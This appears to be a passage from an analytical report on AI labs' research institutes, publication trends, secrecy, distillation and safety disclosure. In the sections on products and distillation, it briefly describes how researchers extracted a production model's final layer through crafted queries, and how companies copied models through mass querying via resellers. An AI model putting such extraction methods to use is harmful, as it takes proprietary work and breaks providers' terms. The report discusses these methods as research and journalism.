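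Meta's policy on open weights changed over the same period. In July 2024 Zuckerberg called open-source AI "the path forward". A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 Meta Superintelligence Labs launched its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed product, saying it hoped to open later versions.

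Meta closed its flagship model while it was still catching up, which doesn't fit the sceptics' theory that labs open their models when they are behind and close them when they lead. Perhaps it had learned from DeepSeek, which had used Llama and then overtaken it. Or it may have spent so much on researchers and chips that giving away the result became hard to justify. Meta did recover. The head of Artificial Analysis told Nolan that by August its models ranked above the strongest that Google had then released. But Meta had changed its leaders, spending, staff and policy on openness within about a year, so its recovery is no better than Google's as evidence that any one change worked.

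### What had protected them

Four things had given the two institutes room to do long-horizon research, and they weakened at different times.

| Protection | DeepMind | FAIR |
|---|---|---|
| A parent with no urgent need of it | Ended with ChatGPT, November 2022 | Ended with the generative AI product group, February 2023 |
| A separate organisation | Ended with the merger, April 2023 | Weakened June 2022; weakened further June 2025 |
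| Distance from headquarters | Staff report a drift to California; Google denies it | Always partial |
| The founder's standing | Hassabis gave up daily control, August 2026 | LeCun gave up management in 2018 and left after November 2025 |

Google tolerated DeepMind, a costly and distant institute that duplicated other research at the company, because its search business seemed safe. When search no longer seemed safe, Google became willing to revise every other arrangement with DeepMind, and the merger followed within five months. Meta reorganised FAIR before it felt the same urgency, but moving FAIR into Reality Labs probably did less harm than creating a product group that competed with it for chips.

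Having a famous founder protected a research institute for longer than the other safeguards did, but it helped less than it appeared to. LeCun had stopped managing FAIR in 2018. His reputation helped FAIR recruit and let him criticise language models in public while Meta spent billions on them, but it didn't secure compute for the lab. Hassabis had much more formal power and kept it by taking on Gemini, which left him less time for the science he had wanted that power to pursue.

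Google turned DeepMind into its product lab, while Meta built a separate product lab and let it outgrow FAIR. DeepMind's researchers therefore kept access to a huge supply of chips, provided they could connect their work to Gemini. FAIR's researchers were freer for a few years to choose their subjects, but had fewer resources to pursue them.

Each institute's parent could always cut its budget. The legal independence that DeepMind's founders sought might have prevented this, and it would have made the 2023 merger much harder. But an independent DeepMind would still have needed another company's chips, and Google was the most likely supplier. Dean's new company is outside Google but still relies on it as an investor and cloud provider. A charter could have protected DeepMind's right to choose its research without guaranteeing the resources to do it.

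### The companies' case for integration

Google's managers reject the claim that they damaged a research institute. 1001rss' *Google DeepMind started moving faster by acting like a startup* reports that Hassabis defended the merger on a podcast. He said that Google already had the ingredients it needed, but in different places, and that combining its AI teams and their compute let the lab work with the focus and pace of a start-up and catch up with its competitors. Gemini 3 supports his argument, since most of the industry thought it had closed the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2025. Two labs with half the chips each would have had trouble training it.

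Integration also brings research to far more people. In August, Pichai and Hassabis reported more than 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app. A result that improves the model reaches them within months, whereas DeepMind's early wins at Go changed very little outside the game.

Research can also benefit from being inside a product company. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to propose computer programs, tests them automatically and builds on the best. Google said that one of AlphaEvolve's discoveries, a better way to schedule work in data centres, recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide, which at Google's size is a large number of chips. AlphaEvolve has also improved on known solutions to some mathematical problems. A separate institute without access to Gemini or Google's data centres could hardly have done either.

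Meta can make a similar but weaker case. Its managers can say that FAIR's ideas now have a direct route into frontier models, and that a company with Llama 4's problems could not let hundreds of AI researchers work on unrelated subjects. But Meta has not identified anything in its new models that came from FAIR, and many of the researchers who might have supplied such ideas have left.

The managers' strongest evidence concerns research that a product can use, so it is of little help in judging research that has no such use, or whose use nobody can yet foresee. AlphaFold was that kind of research, at least for Google. According to Scientific American, Hassabis's decision to make it freely available caused friction inside the company because it brought prestige but little direct revenue.

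### What survives

The most durable work from DeepMind and FAIR has survived partly because it no longer depends on them. AlphaFold's prediction server and public database of more than 200 million predicted structures are still online, and independent groups have built their own versions of AlphaFold 3. PyTorch has belonged to a foundation outside Meta since 2022, so it would remain available even if Meta closed FAIR.

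Isomorphic Labs continues AlphaFold's line of work as a business inside Alphabet. Hassabis founded it in 2021 and still runs it, and several AlphaFold researchers have moved there. The company works with the drug companies Novartis and Eli Lilly, and it raised $600 million in 2025. Selling medicines suits long-term research better than selling chatbots, because drug companies expect to wait years for a product and patents protect the result.

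But Isomorphic also had an interest in what DeepMind published. When DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, it withheld the code and offered a server that did not allow commercial use. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. DeepMind released the code six months later but limited the weights to academic researchers.

Some of the institutes' older habits remain. DeepMind still has people working on fusion and genomics, and a month after the October cuts, Meta released a third version of Segment Anything, with its weights. But these are established programmes, and many of them had strong results before the pressure increased. It is harder to find a new project at either company like AlphaFold in 2018, with a dedicated team, several years to run and no connection to the main product. Kohli's account of DeepMind's strategy suggests that anyone proposing such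 a project would now have to answer the argument that a better Gemini could solve the same problem.

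## Are the labs publishing less?

Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* set out the common view in February 2024. For a decade, companies had lured academics by promising they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT's release, the top AI firms began asking employees to keep their results secret, and in some cases to stop publishing papers. By June 2026, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, was encouraging academics to publish more because frontier labs had cut back, according to The Information (2026).

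Companies' share of conference papers is smaller now than it was around 2020. The evidence that the number of papers they publish has fallen is weaker. It comes mainly from one study, which also found a fall at some universities.

### A smaller share of a much bigger field

Companies' share of experimental papers at five leading AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024 and used a language model to identify those with at least one author who worked for a company. When the researchers checked 160 papers by hand, the model had classified about 96% of them correctly.

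The study's data show a fall in companies' share of papers, though at one point it describes this as a fall in the number of industry papers. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so companies' share could have dropped by 45% without their publishing fewer papers. If companies contributed to 40 of every 100 papers in 2021, for example, their share would have had to fall below 22 in every 100 by 2024 for them to be publishing fewer. A company can also lose share because research is growing elsewhere. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) looked up the affiliations on every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the five conferences, and named Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three hubs of AI research.

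Coakley and colleagues also checked each paper for seven things that help others repeat the work, including code, data and details of the hardware used. Academic papers usually did better until 2017. Since 2018 company papers have done better more often, while their share of papers has levelled off and then fallen.

The study suggests that companies have become more selective about what they publish. The papers they still send to conferences may be essentially academic research by people who keep the habits they learned at university. Or the code and data may no longer give the company an advantage, or releasing them may help its reputation. If a company stops publishing its most valuable work, its remaining papers will look more open on average, even though nobody there has become more willing to share.

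This is a guess, since the study has no information about what companies held back, but its detailed results give it some support. At all five conferences in 2024, academic papers were more likely to share code, while company papers were more likely to say how they had divided their data between training and testing. Competitors can use code, but they gain almost nothing from knowing how a public dataset was divided. Overall, company papers came out ahead in 200 comparisons across the whole period and academic papers in 177, a difference that could easily be chance.

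### A decline that began before ChatGPT

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examines company funding instead of company authorship. Gnewuch and Ruas searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten conferences between 1998 and 2022 for corporate funders. The ten did not include NeurIPS because their database did not cover it. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022.

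This method counts a paper by a university team with a grant from Google but misses one by Google employees that acknowledges no funder. The fall after 2020 may therefore mean that companies were sponsoring fewer academics, and it is weak evidence of what their own researchers were allowed to publish.

This decline began two years before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the peak that Coakley and colleagues found was at least a year before the release. These dates fit poorly with Semafor's explanation. ChatGPT may have made labs more secretive, but something else must have started the fall in their share. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were switching to preprints and their own websites, which are faster and cheaper than conferences, and that some were cutting costs. A company that only changes where it publishes is still sharing its research, though conference reviewers no longer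 check it.

Company-funded papers were still widely cited. Their median was 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. The study also reports that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% and 2% for the other groups, but that comparison is unfair. The percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. Company-funded papers had an h-index of 570, meaning that 570 of them had at least 570 citations each. Publicly funded papers had an h-index of 893, so each needed at least 893 citations to count as highly cited. The medians are a better guide, and they suggest that a large company can publish less at conferences without losing much influence.

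### The fall at Google DeepMind

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers instead of shares. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies and six American universities. Most came from OpenAlex, a free database of research that includes most papers on the preprint site arXiv, and the team added papers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. It gave each institution

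credit for a paper = its authors ÷ all the paper's authors,

so a company with two of a paper's ten authors received 0.2 of a paper.

Published output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which Strauss and colleagues counted together with the rest of Google. They think DeepMind may have deliberately published less to protect itself from competitors, and that its new responsibility for Gemini probably also contributed.

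But Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also showed notable declines. Universities have no chatbot products to protect from competitors, and the number of papers at the big conferences was rising fast that year. Some of the fall may therefore be due to the database being slow to record recent papers or their authors' employers. DeepMind's fall was steeper than the universities', so slow recording probably doesn't explain all of it.

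The database also appears to have missed the main version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. All the OpenAI papers in the study had 17,709 in total.

The companies' safety papers were mostly about testing models and alignment (getting models to do what people intend). They left research on ethics and bias largely to universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for topics that matter once a model is in use. The counts below divide each paper among institutions by their share of its authors.

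| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

The universities published 2.3 times as many papers as the companies overall, but barely more on errors and almost seven times as many on misinformation. Customers complain about errors, so a company has a commercial reason to study them. A paper showing that its product spreads falsehoods or keeps people hooked could end up in a lawsuit. None of the papers in the sample covered addiction or users' attachment to chatbots. However, the search was crude. It looked only for hospitals, clinicians and health insurance when searching for medical papers, so it would have missed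 a paper on diagnosis that mentioned none of them.

### One company, three counts

Google shows how much depends on the measure.

| What was counted | Period | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Google's papers at NeurIPS, including DeepMind's | 2025 | Over 175 |
| Generative AI papers by Google and DeepMind, mostly from OpenAlex, credited by share of authors | January 2020 to March 2025 | 969 |
| Papers on DeepMind's own website | 2023 to 2025 | 233 |

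The first figure comes from Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025). The conference accepted 5,290 papers, according to NeurIPS (2025), so Google contributed to about 3% of them. The second figure, from Strauss and colleagues, works out at about 185 papers a year. The third, from the personal blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), works out at fewer than 80 a year.

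The three counts measure different things, which is why Google appears to have published about as many papers at one conference in 2025 as it had been publishing everywhere in a typical year. Google's own figure presumably includes papers that its researchers wrote with many outsiders, and covers every subject at the conference. Strauss and colleagues counted only generative AI papers and divided the credit for joint work. DeepMind's website leaves out the rest of Google and lists only what the lab chooses to list. Only the count by Strauss and colleagues shows a steep fall, and comparing one year's figure from one row with another year's figure from a different row is misleading.

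Whether a paper counts as industry or academic also depends on the study. Suppose a student on an internship at Google writes a paper with nine people at a university, and the senior author is a professor there. Coakley and colleagues would call it an industry paper, and Strauss and colleagues would credit Google with a tenth of it. Gnewuch and Ruas would count it only if the acknowledgements mentioned company funding. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, would assign it to the university because they went by the senior author's employer. Their sample was 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. They assigned 1,425 to companies and 4,851 to universities, though Google and Microsoft each had more than any university.

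The results also depend on which conferences a study covers. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took affiliations from the papers and ranked Google seventh among companies, with 57 papers to Alibaba's 544. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that collaboration with companies grew slightly between 2020 and 2024 in one part of the field, though the other studies might have led a reader to expect a fall.

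Anthropic, one of the most cited labs in AI, is the extreme case of a database missing a lab's papers. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex. When they added the company's website to their search, they counted 62 papers, which had more than 8,000 citations.

### Start-ups, and counts that reach 2025

John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues studied how much AI start-ups had published up to 2025. Celina Zhao described the study in Science in July 2026, in an article that Roughly Daily quotes. The team identified 317 "unicorns", private AI companies worth more than $1 billion, and found 2,077 papers and preprints whose first or last author worked at one. More than half the companies had none, and the 317 companies together produced about one in every 1,000 AI papers published in 2025.

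OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations in the sample, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the qualifying papers. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, told Science that this reflected companies' incentives: "The company's job is to advance money."

These figures show that AI start-ups publish little, but not that they publish less than they used to. The study leaves out Google and Meta, which are not start-ups, and it doesn't count blog posts or technical reports. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Science that many companies now announce their research in those formats. He thought where they published mattered less than whether they released enough code, data or weights for others to check the work.

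None of these counts covers 2026, and a simple count for that year would mislead by making OpenAI look more open than ever. In October it released 722 mathematics papers, more than eleven times as many as Strauss and colleagues credited it with from January 2020 to March 2025. These papers don't explain how OpenAI built the model that wrote them.

### Safety papers and the rest

If labs hold back results that help competitors, we would expect them to publish less about capabilities but keep publishing about safety. Few studies separate the two. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. It included papers that appeared on one of the companies' websites or whose first author listed one of them as an affiliation. Strauss and colleagues, who used a broader definition, classed 16% of company papers as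 safety and reliability research, compared with 12% of university papers.

The blog post that counted DeepMind's papers is rougher, but it follows the split to the end of 2025. Its author collected 59 items from OpenAI's website, 86 from Anthropic's and the 233 from DeepMind's, and had a language model judge from the titles which were about safety. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. The author had not expected the fall at Anthropic, and suggested that people working on products such as Claude Code might simply have begun to write more.

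A title is weak evidence of what a paper contains, and the post counts a long paper and a short announcement equally. It also compares safety only with everything else, which groups new training methods with reports on how customers use a product.

Even if counted perfectly, the share of a lab's papers that are about safety would be a poor guide to how much safety research it does. Suppose a lab produces 100 results a year, 20 of them about safety. If it publishes them all, safety makes up 20% of its papers. If it then withholds half of the other 80, safety makes up a third, although nobody has moved to safety work. OpenAI's rising share could mean more safety research, more secrecy about everything else, or both. Figures for compute, such as the 6% of research compute that Anthropic said it used for safety, avoid this problem, though they understate work that needs people more than chips.

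### What a count leaves out

Counting papers gives OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which omitted the method, the same weight as Google's paper on the transformer, which explained it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* noted in explaining the company's lower transparency score. Such omissions are better evidence of growing secrecy than any fall in the number of papers, because a lab could publish many papers and leave its most important method out of all of them.

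Ordinary papers also leave things out, often with no intention to hide them. Hao and colleagues found that only about 17% of papers on foundation models said how many graphics processors the work had used. They then surveyed authors and were able to compare the answers with the published figures for 140 papers. In 46% of these cases, the authors had used more processors than the paper reported. Some explained that they had run experiments they left out of the paper. A competitor could learn much of what it wants to know from those experiments, including which ideas failed.

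Delays also distort the yearly totals. If a lab that finishes 100 papers a year at a steady rate applies a six-month embargo like DeepMind's to all of them, starting in January, it will publish about 50 that year and 100 in every later year. A delay therefore lowers the total for one year, while a refusal to publish lowers it permanently. The count by Strauss and colleagues covers only one full year after DeepMind's peak, which is too short to distinguish the two.

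Staff may also have moved to work that nobody would have published, whatever the rules. When DeepMind and FAIR reorganised around products, researchers who had written papers began improving models instead, so they would have published less even if their employers had approved every paper. Other staff left, and a quarter of those who quit DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, according to figures from the research firm Zeki in Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026). Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's stricter publication rules may have made it less attractive. But Anthropic publishes far fewer papers than Google, so most of those who went there were probably not looking for more freedom to publish.

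Tracking individual researchers would help separate these causes. If people publish less after joining a lab but continue the same kind of work, the lab's rules are the likely reason. The labs could answer the question more directly, without revealing any methods, by reporting how many researchers they employed each year, how many papers those researchers submitted for publication review, and how many the reviewers approved, delayed or refused.

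## Does secrecy keep a lab ahead?

Secrecy costs a lab money, deprives it of outsiders' corrections, and drives away some of the people it wants to hire. If a lab's reasons are commercial, secrecy is worthwhile only when competitors can't soon learn or rediscover what the lab has hidden. Competitors can hire the lab's staff, study its products, copy its models' answers, find the same idea themselves, or steal it.

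### What the transformer taught Google

People in the industry often treat Google's June 2017 paper on the transformer as a warning, because it gave OpenAI the design behind ChatGPT.

Google lost its lead mainly by holding back a product, which weakens the warning against publishing. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT came out. Google had used transformers in its search engine since 2019 and announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, but it didn't open a chatbot to the public until March 2023. It also couldn't have counted on keeping the design secret for five years, because the design built on work that other researchers had published in 2014, and all eight of the paper's authors eventually left the company.

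### Staff who change employer

Ideas spread most easily when people carry them in memory. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code, which an engineer can remember without copying a file.

Most American frontier labs are in California, where the law makes it easy to leave for a competitor. A non-compete agreement bars employees from working for a competitor for some time after they leave. California has refused to enforce nearly all such agreements since 1872, and since 2024 its ban has explicitly covered those signed in other states. Its courts also won't block a move just because the employee would inevitably use what they know. An engineer can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. Trade-secret law still forbids the engineer from taking documents or passing on confidential methods, but they will remember which experiments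 failed.

Britain does enforce reasonable non-competes. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to agreements lasting up to a year, on full pay. After a year much of what they know will be out of date.

Such agreements do seem to make people less likely to leave. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that after Michigan began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident, its inventors became less likely to change employers than inventors in similar states.

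In AI, whole teams have moved. The people who led the training of GPT-3 left OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 and had trained the first Claude by the spring of 2022. Two researchers who co-wrote the first Llama paper helped found Mistral in April 2023, which released a competitive small model that September. Outsiders can date these moves, and more recent ones such as Noam Shazeer's to OpenAI, but can't tell which ideas the researchers took with them.

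### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. It withheld the training method and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. DeepSeek demonstrated its own reasoning model on 20 November, then published R1, with the weights and a description of the method, on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, against 79.2% for the December version of o1.

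The interval was 130 days. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gets the same figure by a different method, counting back from R1's release to the first closed model with an equal score on a combined index of tests.

OpenAI gave competitors some help when it announced o1. It disclosed that the model had learned through large-scale reinforcement learning, and published graphs showing that accuracy rose with both the amount of training and the time spent thinking. Competitors then knew that the approach worked and was worth devoting chips to. DeepSeek also had a head start, because it had published its own reinforcement learning method seven months before o1 appeared.

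Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced a reasoning model trained in a similar way on the same day as R1. The timing suggests that any good team that had seen o1 could have worked out the idea. Copying could also explain it, and OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of it. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned from OpenAI's reasoning, though the web pages used to train the underlying model probably included some text from other companies' AI. Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley used its method to train a small model to reason through a number puzzle, for about $30 and without any answers from o1. Copying was therefore unnecessary, though DeepSeek may still have done some.

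OpenAI's lead was much longer than 130 days if measured from discovery. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI researchers were excited about a project called Q*, which could solve school mathematics problems and later became o1. Counting from that report, OpenAI was about 14 months ahead of R1. Secrecy seems to have protected its lead well until it had a product to sell.

Products can reveal technical details as well as hints. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues sent carefully chosen requests to OpenAI's paid service and recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had kept secret. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

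### Distillation and the American accusation

In distillation, a developer sends thousands of questions to a stronger model, keeps the best answers, and trains its own model to produce answers like them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. By November 2024, two months after o1 appeared, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had selected about 5,000 of o1's answers. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve an Alibaba model.

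Keeping a training method secret doesn't stop others from copying a model, because they need only its answers. A lab can hide its model's reasoning, as OpenAI did, or try to catch the copiers.

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of "industrial-scale" distillation. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, often through resellers that disguised where the requests came from. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it made DeepSeek's published training costs misleading. They advised American labs to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Customers suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing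 why.

The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But by Epoch AI's dates, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. At least eight of the twelve came out after R1, and o1 is not on the list. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek issued later. Even so, distilling GPT-5 can't explain how DeepSeek caught up with o1, because it did so seven months before GPT-5 came out.

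The accusation against Moonshot fits the dates better. The agencies said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Going by Raschka's figures, Fable 5 was released around 9 June 2026, and Kimi K3 was available by 21 August. If the agencies are right, Moonshot needed less than eleven weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them.

One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. It is standard, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

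The evidence that labs use distillation heavily is stronger than the evidence that it is the main cause. Testing the second claim would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, and nobody has published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model. Distillation is also limited because a company can copy only a model that is already available. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

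### Theft

The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's designs from staff discussions. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account over about a year from May 2022. He was also secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

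Stealing a model's weights would do more immediate damage, because the thief would have a finished product. The first Llama's weights spread quickly after they leaked in March 2023. But the thief would fall behind again without the methods and chips to train the next model.

### What six months are worth

The value of a delay depends on how fast the field is moving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for METR, found that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it. If a lab is *t* months ahead, its models can complete tasks longer than its competitor's by a factor of

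2^(t/3.6).

For a six-month delay, such as DeepMind's embargo, the factor is 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. If the leader's model could manage 27-hour tasks, the competitor's would manage tasks of about eight and a half hours.

The rate is fairly solid for the tasks METR uses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%. A 10% change would put the factor between 2.9 and 3.6. The choice of period and tasks matters more. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) used a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which would give a factor of only 2.1 for six months.

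In nearly every case, 3.2 is an upper bound on what one withheld idea is worth. It describes a competitor that stands completely still for six months. A competitor that lacks one idea still gets new chips, collects more data and makes discoveries of its own. If the idea accounts for a share *s* of the field's progress, the factor falls to

2^(s × 6/3.6).

With *s* at a tenth, the leader's models could complete tasks only about 12% longer than the competitor's. The advantage is smaller still if the competitor finds the idea, or a substitute, before the six months end. An idea could exceed the bound only if it was worth more than everything else the field achieved in half a year, which may be true of the transformer but is not true of a typical embargoed paper.

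An idea that a lab keeps secret can be worth a lot of money even if it doesn't put the lab ahead. At Anthropic's current rate of spending on compute, a method that cut its compute costs by 5% would save about $500 million a quarter.

### How far behind are open models?

The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is the nearest thing to a public measure of how long a lead lasts. By Raschka's count, on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

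Other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI uses its own index of general ability, and reported in *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Mozilla compared the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. *how far behind are open models*, on LessWrong, a discussion site for AI researchers and others, compared models on 17 tests and separated the tests with public questions from those with private ones.

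| What was measured | Source | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| The same, American open models only | Raschka | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Tests with public questions | *how far behind are open models* | 4–6 months |
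| Tests with private questions | *how far behind are open models* | 8–10 months |

The difference between scores on public and private tests suggests that some open models look better than they are, because developers can train for questions they have seen. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) adds that every test belongs to a particular era, so a single set of tests can't fairly track the gap between open and closed models over several years. It also says that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, despite its scores, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that Anthropic's revenue depends on.

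When open models catch up, customers can pay much less. Björkegren cites two studies that found open models selling for 70% to 90% less than closed models of equal ability. A lead of a few months is therefore valuable, but a lab has to keep renewing it.

The gap between closed and open models reflects access to chips as well as secrecy, because most of the best open models come from Chinese companies that US export controls keep short of chips. Even if OpenAI published all its methods, Moonshot would still have fewer chips to use them on. Release dates are also an imperfect measure of the gap, since closed labs often have stronger models they haven't released.

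Two comparisons give conflicting evidence on whether secrecy keeps a lab ahead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though the GPT-5 figure is very tentative. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored 148 on Epoch's index to GPT-5's 150, a difference within the margin of error. Moonshot evidently had, or had copied, most of the knowledge it needed. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, but its Ergo, the American open model in Raschka's count, is about six months behind. This suggests that chips alone are not enough, though Amazon may have used only a small share of its chips for Ergo.

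### Knowledge that stays hidden

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate know-how from compute. They collected the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In simplified form, they estimated

score = a + b × log(compute) + period + company + error.

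The period term measures progress that all developers share, and the company term measures how much better one developer does than others with the same compute.

Compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. Know-how mattered more for smaller models, where some companies matched others' scores with as little as one-sixtieth of the compute. If this is right, a frontier lab protects its lead mainly by buying chips, and its secrets mostly help it build cheap models.

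The company term is a loose measure of secrecy, however. DeepSeek, which publishes its methods, has one too, and Microsoft has by far the largest. Microsoft's small Phi models were trained partly on text generated by OpenAI's models, so some of Microsoft's "secret sauce" may be distillation. The data also end just as reasoning models were spreading, and a fixed term for each company doesn't measure how long any secret lasted.

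Written instructions often leave out what matters most. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. He found that no lab succeeded using published papers alone, and that the successful labs had been in contact with people who had already built one. Something similar may have happened at Meta, which had plenty of chips and experienced researchers. DeepSeek published R1's method in January 2025, but Llama 4 still disappointed developers that April, though three months may have been too short to use the method fully. Meta then spent heavily on hiring people from other labs, which is consistent with believing that they had knowledge it lacked.

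Data and small improvements are also hard to copy. A lab with hundreds of millions of users learns which requests its models fail, and competitors can't see those records. A training run may combine dozens of minor changes, each a gain of a few per cent. An engineer who leaves may know five of them, and some may work only in combination with the rest. The redactions to METR's report suggest that Anthropic thinks it has such knowledge, though competitors may already have found some of it.

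### Dated records

Known cases give a biased picture, because outsiders learn about a secret only once it gets out. A method that one lab has kept to itself since 2023 would not appear in any list of leaks.

Dated records would show whether secrecy keeps a lab ahead. For each important method, they would need to show when the first lab got it to work at a useful scale, when each competitor did, and whether the competitor hired someone, read a paper, copied a product or worked it out alone. The labs' experiment logs probably contain most of these dates. An auditor could compare published methods with similar ones that labs withheld. If competitors took three months to adopt the published methods and nine to acquire the withheld ones, secrecy would add about six months to a lab's lead.

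The labs could start by disclosing when they developed methods that everyone now uses. For example, OpenAI could publish the date it first got o1's training method to work. This would no longer help any competitor, and it would show how long OpenAI's most valuable recent secret lasted.

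## What secrecy hides from regulators and the public

A lab can keep its training methods secret and still disclose how dangerous its models are. Competitors would value details of a training run, the data mix or a list of failed experiments. To judge risk, outsiders mostly need other facts, few of which would help a competitor much: how a model did on tests of dangerous abilities, what has gone wrong, how the lab uses its unreleased models, and whether its own staff think it is being careful.

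Some of the information that regulators need could also help competitors or attackers. Competitors can learn what is now possible from a high score on a hacking test, and a detailed account of a failed safeguard may help attackers. These are reasons to tell a regulator or auditor in confidence rather than withhold the information from everyone. Leading labs accepted roughly this division in a pledge they signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They could leave commercial secrets out of their public reports if disclosure would do harm "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but were to share the details with their home governments, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

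### Late system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. It had promised such reports at the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code of conduct that October, and again in Seoul. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A six-page card appeared about three weeks after the launch, and a longer report followed in late June.

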